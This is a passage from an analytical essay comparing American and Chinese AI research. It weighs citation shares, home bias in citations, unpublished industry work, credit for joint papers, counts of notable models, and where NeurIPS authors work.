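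| Data | Country | Share of AI papers | Share of citations or top papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2024, all citations | China | 17.8% | 20.6% | 1.2 |
| | US | 7.3% | 12.6% | 1.7 |
| AlShebli and colleagues, 2000–2021, top-1% papers | China | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| | US | 25.2% | 43.9% | 1.7 |
| Hung, 2025, high-impact papers | China | about 38% | about 48% | 1.3 |
| | US | 13–14% | 13–14% | 1.0 |

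In Stanford HAI's data, the average American paper had about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese paper. But the country was unknown for 39% of the papers in the database, which makes the ratios unreliable. The American share of papers fell by about three percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while the American share of citations barely changed. The American ratio for 2023 was therefore only about 1.3. American research is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. More likely, many little-cited American papers from 2024 lacked a country label.

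The figures from AlShebli and colleagues are closer to what AI2 measured. About 1.7% of American papers reached the top 1%, compared with 0.6% of Chinese papers. But they combine 22 years, during which China's share of top-1% papers rose and the American share slipped, so they understate how well recent Chinese papers do. Hung's provisional figures suggest that China leads in both the number of papers and the share that become highly cited.

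A lead that comes from size can still matter. The number of strong papers a country publishes is a better guide to where most of the influential new work is being done than the fraction of its papers that are strong. That fraction, like average citations, can also rise just because the country publishes fewer weak papers.

Publishing many poor papers does little to raise a country's share of top papers. Suppose a country has 3,000 of the 10,000 papers in the most-cited tenth, and then publishes another 10,000 papers that nobody cites. The top tenth grows by 1,000 places, but these go to the next most-cited papers from every country. The country's share stays close to 30%, while the fraction of its own papers that reach the top tenth falls. A large number of poor papers therefore cannot explain China's lead, though a large number of reasonably good ones could.

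### Who cites Chinese papers

Citations are better evidence of quality when they come from researchers with no reason to favor the author. In *Paper tiger?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) examined how much countries depend on citations from their own researchers. They used Web of Science to trace 202 million citations to 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading journals across 20 fields. They divided each citing and cited paper among countries by its authors' addresses.

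A large country will receive many citations from home simply because it has many researchers. To allow for this, Qiu and colleagues defined home bias as follows:

Home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − the country's share of the world's papers

Home bias is the share of citations to a country's papers that come from that country, minus the country's share of all papers. It would be zero if researchers cited papers without regard to country. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, a home bias of 42.3 percentage points. American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the US, a home bias of 15.9 points. Iran and India came closest to China, at 23.2 points each.

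China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields, including computer science, the field closest to AI. The exceptions were space science, where Iran's was larger, and pharmacology, where Brazil's was. Distance and language differences between countries did not account for the result.

Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the number expected without home bias, which cuts the country's total citations by its home bias. China's total falls by 42.3%, from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, while the US total falls by 15.9%, from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind the US, the UK and Germany.

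A similar discount could change a ranking of individual papers. At these national rates, a Chinese paper would need about 1.5 times as many citations as an American paper to rank equally. This would matter most where the two countries are close, as they were in top-1% AI papers in 2021. But Qiu and colleagues did not rank individual papers, and the most-cited papers may get a larger or smaller share of their citations from home than other papers do.

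Their ranking is also weak evidence about current AI research. It covers all the sciences and adds up citations over a 22-year period, including many years when China published little. It includes only journals, but AI researchers present much of their most important work at conferences.

Other evidence suggests that AI follows the general pattern. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) reports that Chinese AI papers received at most half of their citations from abroad, while American ones received more than half. CSET found that highly cited Chinese AI papers received 35% of their citations from abroad. These comparisons don't account for the number of researchers in each country, so they don't measure home bias.

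The trend is less clear. Qiu and colleagues found that China's home bias grew steadily from 28.5% for articles published in 2000. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) concludes instead that the bias is shrinking. It tries to separate a real preference for Chinese work from the effect of China's rapidly growing number of papers.

### Favoritism, neglect or shared interests

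Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers may cite colleagues and senior figures who can influence their funding or promotion, but they did not test this explanation. They checked whether home citations came from articles on similar topics, using papers by 751 leading chemists outside the US. In countries with little home bias, home citations were more likely than foreign ones to come from related articles. For Chinese papers, there was no clear difference between home and foreign citations, so Chinese home citations looked less relevant than home citations elsewhere.

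Home bias can also be high because foreign researchers overlook a country's work. Suppose a Chinese paper deserves 60 citations from China and 60 from abroad. If it receives all of them, half come from home. If foreign researchers overlook it half the time, it receives only 30 from abroad, and the home share rises to 67%. The paper has then lost 30 foreign citations, and the adjustment would also discount its Chinese citations more heavily, even though Chinese researchers have done nothing different.

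There are signs of such neglect in AI. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (2022) examined citations by papers at the NeurIPS conference. Chinese papers made up 34% of the NeurIPS papers in the data but received only 9% of American citations. American institutions cited Chinese papers less often than they cited European ones, although there were six times as many Chinese papers.

Chinese authors at NeurIPS gave 34% of their citations to American papers and 21% to Chinese ones, while American authors gave 41% to American papers. Some of the imbalance may arise because the cited papers date from years when China produced less research, and because Chinese researchers who publish at NeurIPS follow foreign work more closely than other Chinese researchers do. Still, these figures do not fit the idea that Chinese AI researchers mainly cite one another.

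*Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) describes a similar imbalance across the sciences. Researchers in both countries strongly prefer to cite domestic work, but Chinese researchers are far more inclined to cite American research than Americans are to cite Chinese research.

Researchers can also have good reasons to cite colleagues in their own country. They may work on the same problems, share data and hear about each other's results sooner. *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024) found that when a country's preference for its own research grew, its scientific system tended to be stronger, although its research covered fewer topics. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat all of a country's extra citations to its own work as favors.

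### Research that companies do not publish

Citation counts cover only published research, and companies do not publish much of their AI research. According to Stanford HAI, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Yet industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the code used to train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing basic facts about several of their largest models, such as how much data they used.

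This secrecy probably lowers the American share of top papers more than China's. In 2024, industry accounted for about a quarter of American AI papers with known affiliations, compared with 18% of Chinese ones. Hung also links the decline in the American share of papers to researchers moving from universities to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. Deep learning specialists and researchers with highly cited work are among the most likely to move.

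The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody can count papers that companies decided not to write. Chinese companies may also keep important work to themselves. Leaving out secret work makes sense if the aim is to measure influence on other researchers, who cannot build on it directly. The omission matters much more when people use citation counts to judge which country has the most advanced AI.

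Databases also miss some published Chinese work. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) reports 4,365 articles on machine learning with Chinese affiliations in Scopus. A search for the equivalent Chinese term in CNKI, a Chinese database, returned 10,733 results. Including these articles would greatly increase China's total paper count but might add few papers to the top 1%, since most researchers outside China cannot read them.

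### Credit for joint papers

AlShebli and colleagues found that joint papers by American and Chinese researchers tend to be more influential. They matched these papers with others from the same year that had the same team size and last-author affiliation. Chinese-led papers received more citations when they had American coauthors throughout 2000–2021. American-led papers received no more citations with Chinese coauthors in the first decade, but they did in the last five years.

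The citation advantage of international teams remained when AlShebli and colleagues counted only citations from abroad, so home citations do not fully explain it. It also remained when they compared papers with the same last author. But the most promising projects may attract international teams, so the comparison cannot show that working together made the papers better.

The finding makes it harder to divide top papers between the two countries. Whole counting gives both countries full credit for work that each might have done less well alone. The last-author rule gives all the credit to the country of the last author, who usually heads the laboratory, even if most of the authors work in the other country.

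Many of these partnerships come from researchers who have moved between the countries. AI scientists who had moved from the US to China had an American coauthor on about 54% of their later papers, compared with 3% for similar scientists in China who had not made that move. Those who had moved from China to the US had a Chinese coauthor on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for similar scientists in the US. The two countries' shares therefore partly reflect the work of one research community spread across both.

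### Novelty, models and researchers

AlShebli and colleagues compared AI papers by novelty, which does not depend on citation counts. They looked for papers that drew on unusual combinations of journals or used unusual combinations of keywords. By the journal measure, China had caught up with the US in its share of the most novel 1% of papers, but by the keyword measure it was still behind. An unusual combination can be a poor idea, so novelty does not directly measure quality either. The data end in 2021, before the rapid growth of work on large language models.

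The US is further ahead in building AI systems. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the US in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. The research group Epoch AI selects these models because they advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or are highly cited. The list therefore partly reflects citations, but it also includes systems whose developers published little about how they work.

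A model count is better evidence of a country's ability to turn research into working systems, which also takes money, chips and engineers. But OpenAI and Google produced 31 of the 95 models, so their release schedules can noticeably change the American total. Epoch AI also chooses the models by hand and does not try to list every one. And a country could do excellent work on theory or robotics without much effect on the count.

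More of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS work in China than in the US. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment (September 2026), sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6% worked in China and 34.2% in the US. In 2022, 27.1% worked in China and 46.4% in the US.

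Reviewers accept papers for NeurIPS before other researchers have had time to cite them, so this measure avoids lag and home bias in citations. With such a large sample, chance is unlikely to explain China's lead. The estimate of the change since 2022 is less precise, because the earlier sample was much smaller. The study counts people instead of papers, so a paper with ten authors in China adds more to China's share than a paper with two authors in California adds to the US share.

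The Carnegie Endowment figures also show how much American research depends on people educated in China. Of the 2025 authors, 57% earned their undergraduate degrees in China and only 13% in the US. The US still gained more researchers from abroad than it lost, while China lost more than it gained. But 69% of the authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. Ma and Yang think the likely reasons are China's growing AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The second reason fits Cady and Etzioni's warning about obstacles to foreign students and scholars.

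Kai-Fu Lee's objection was about a small group of highly influential scientists. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, so its authors are a much larger group, and China's lead among them does not refute his objection.
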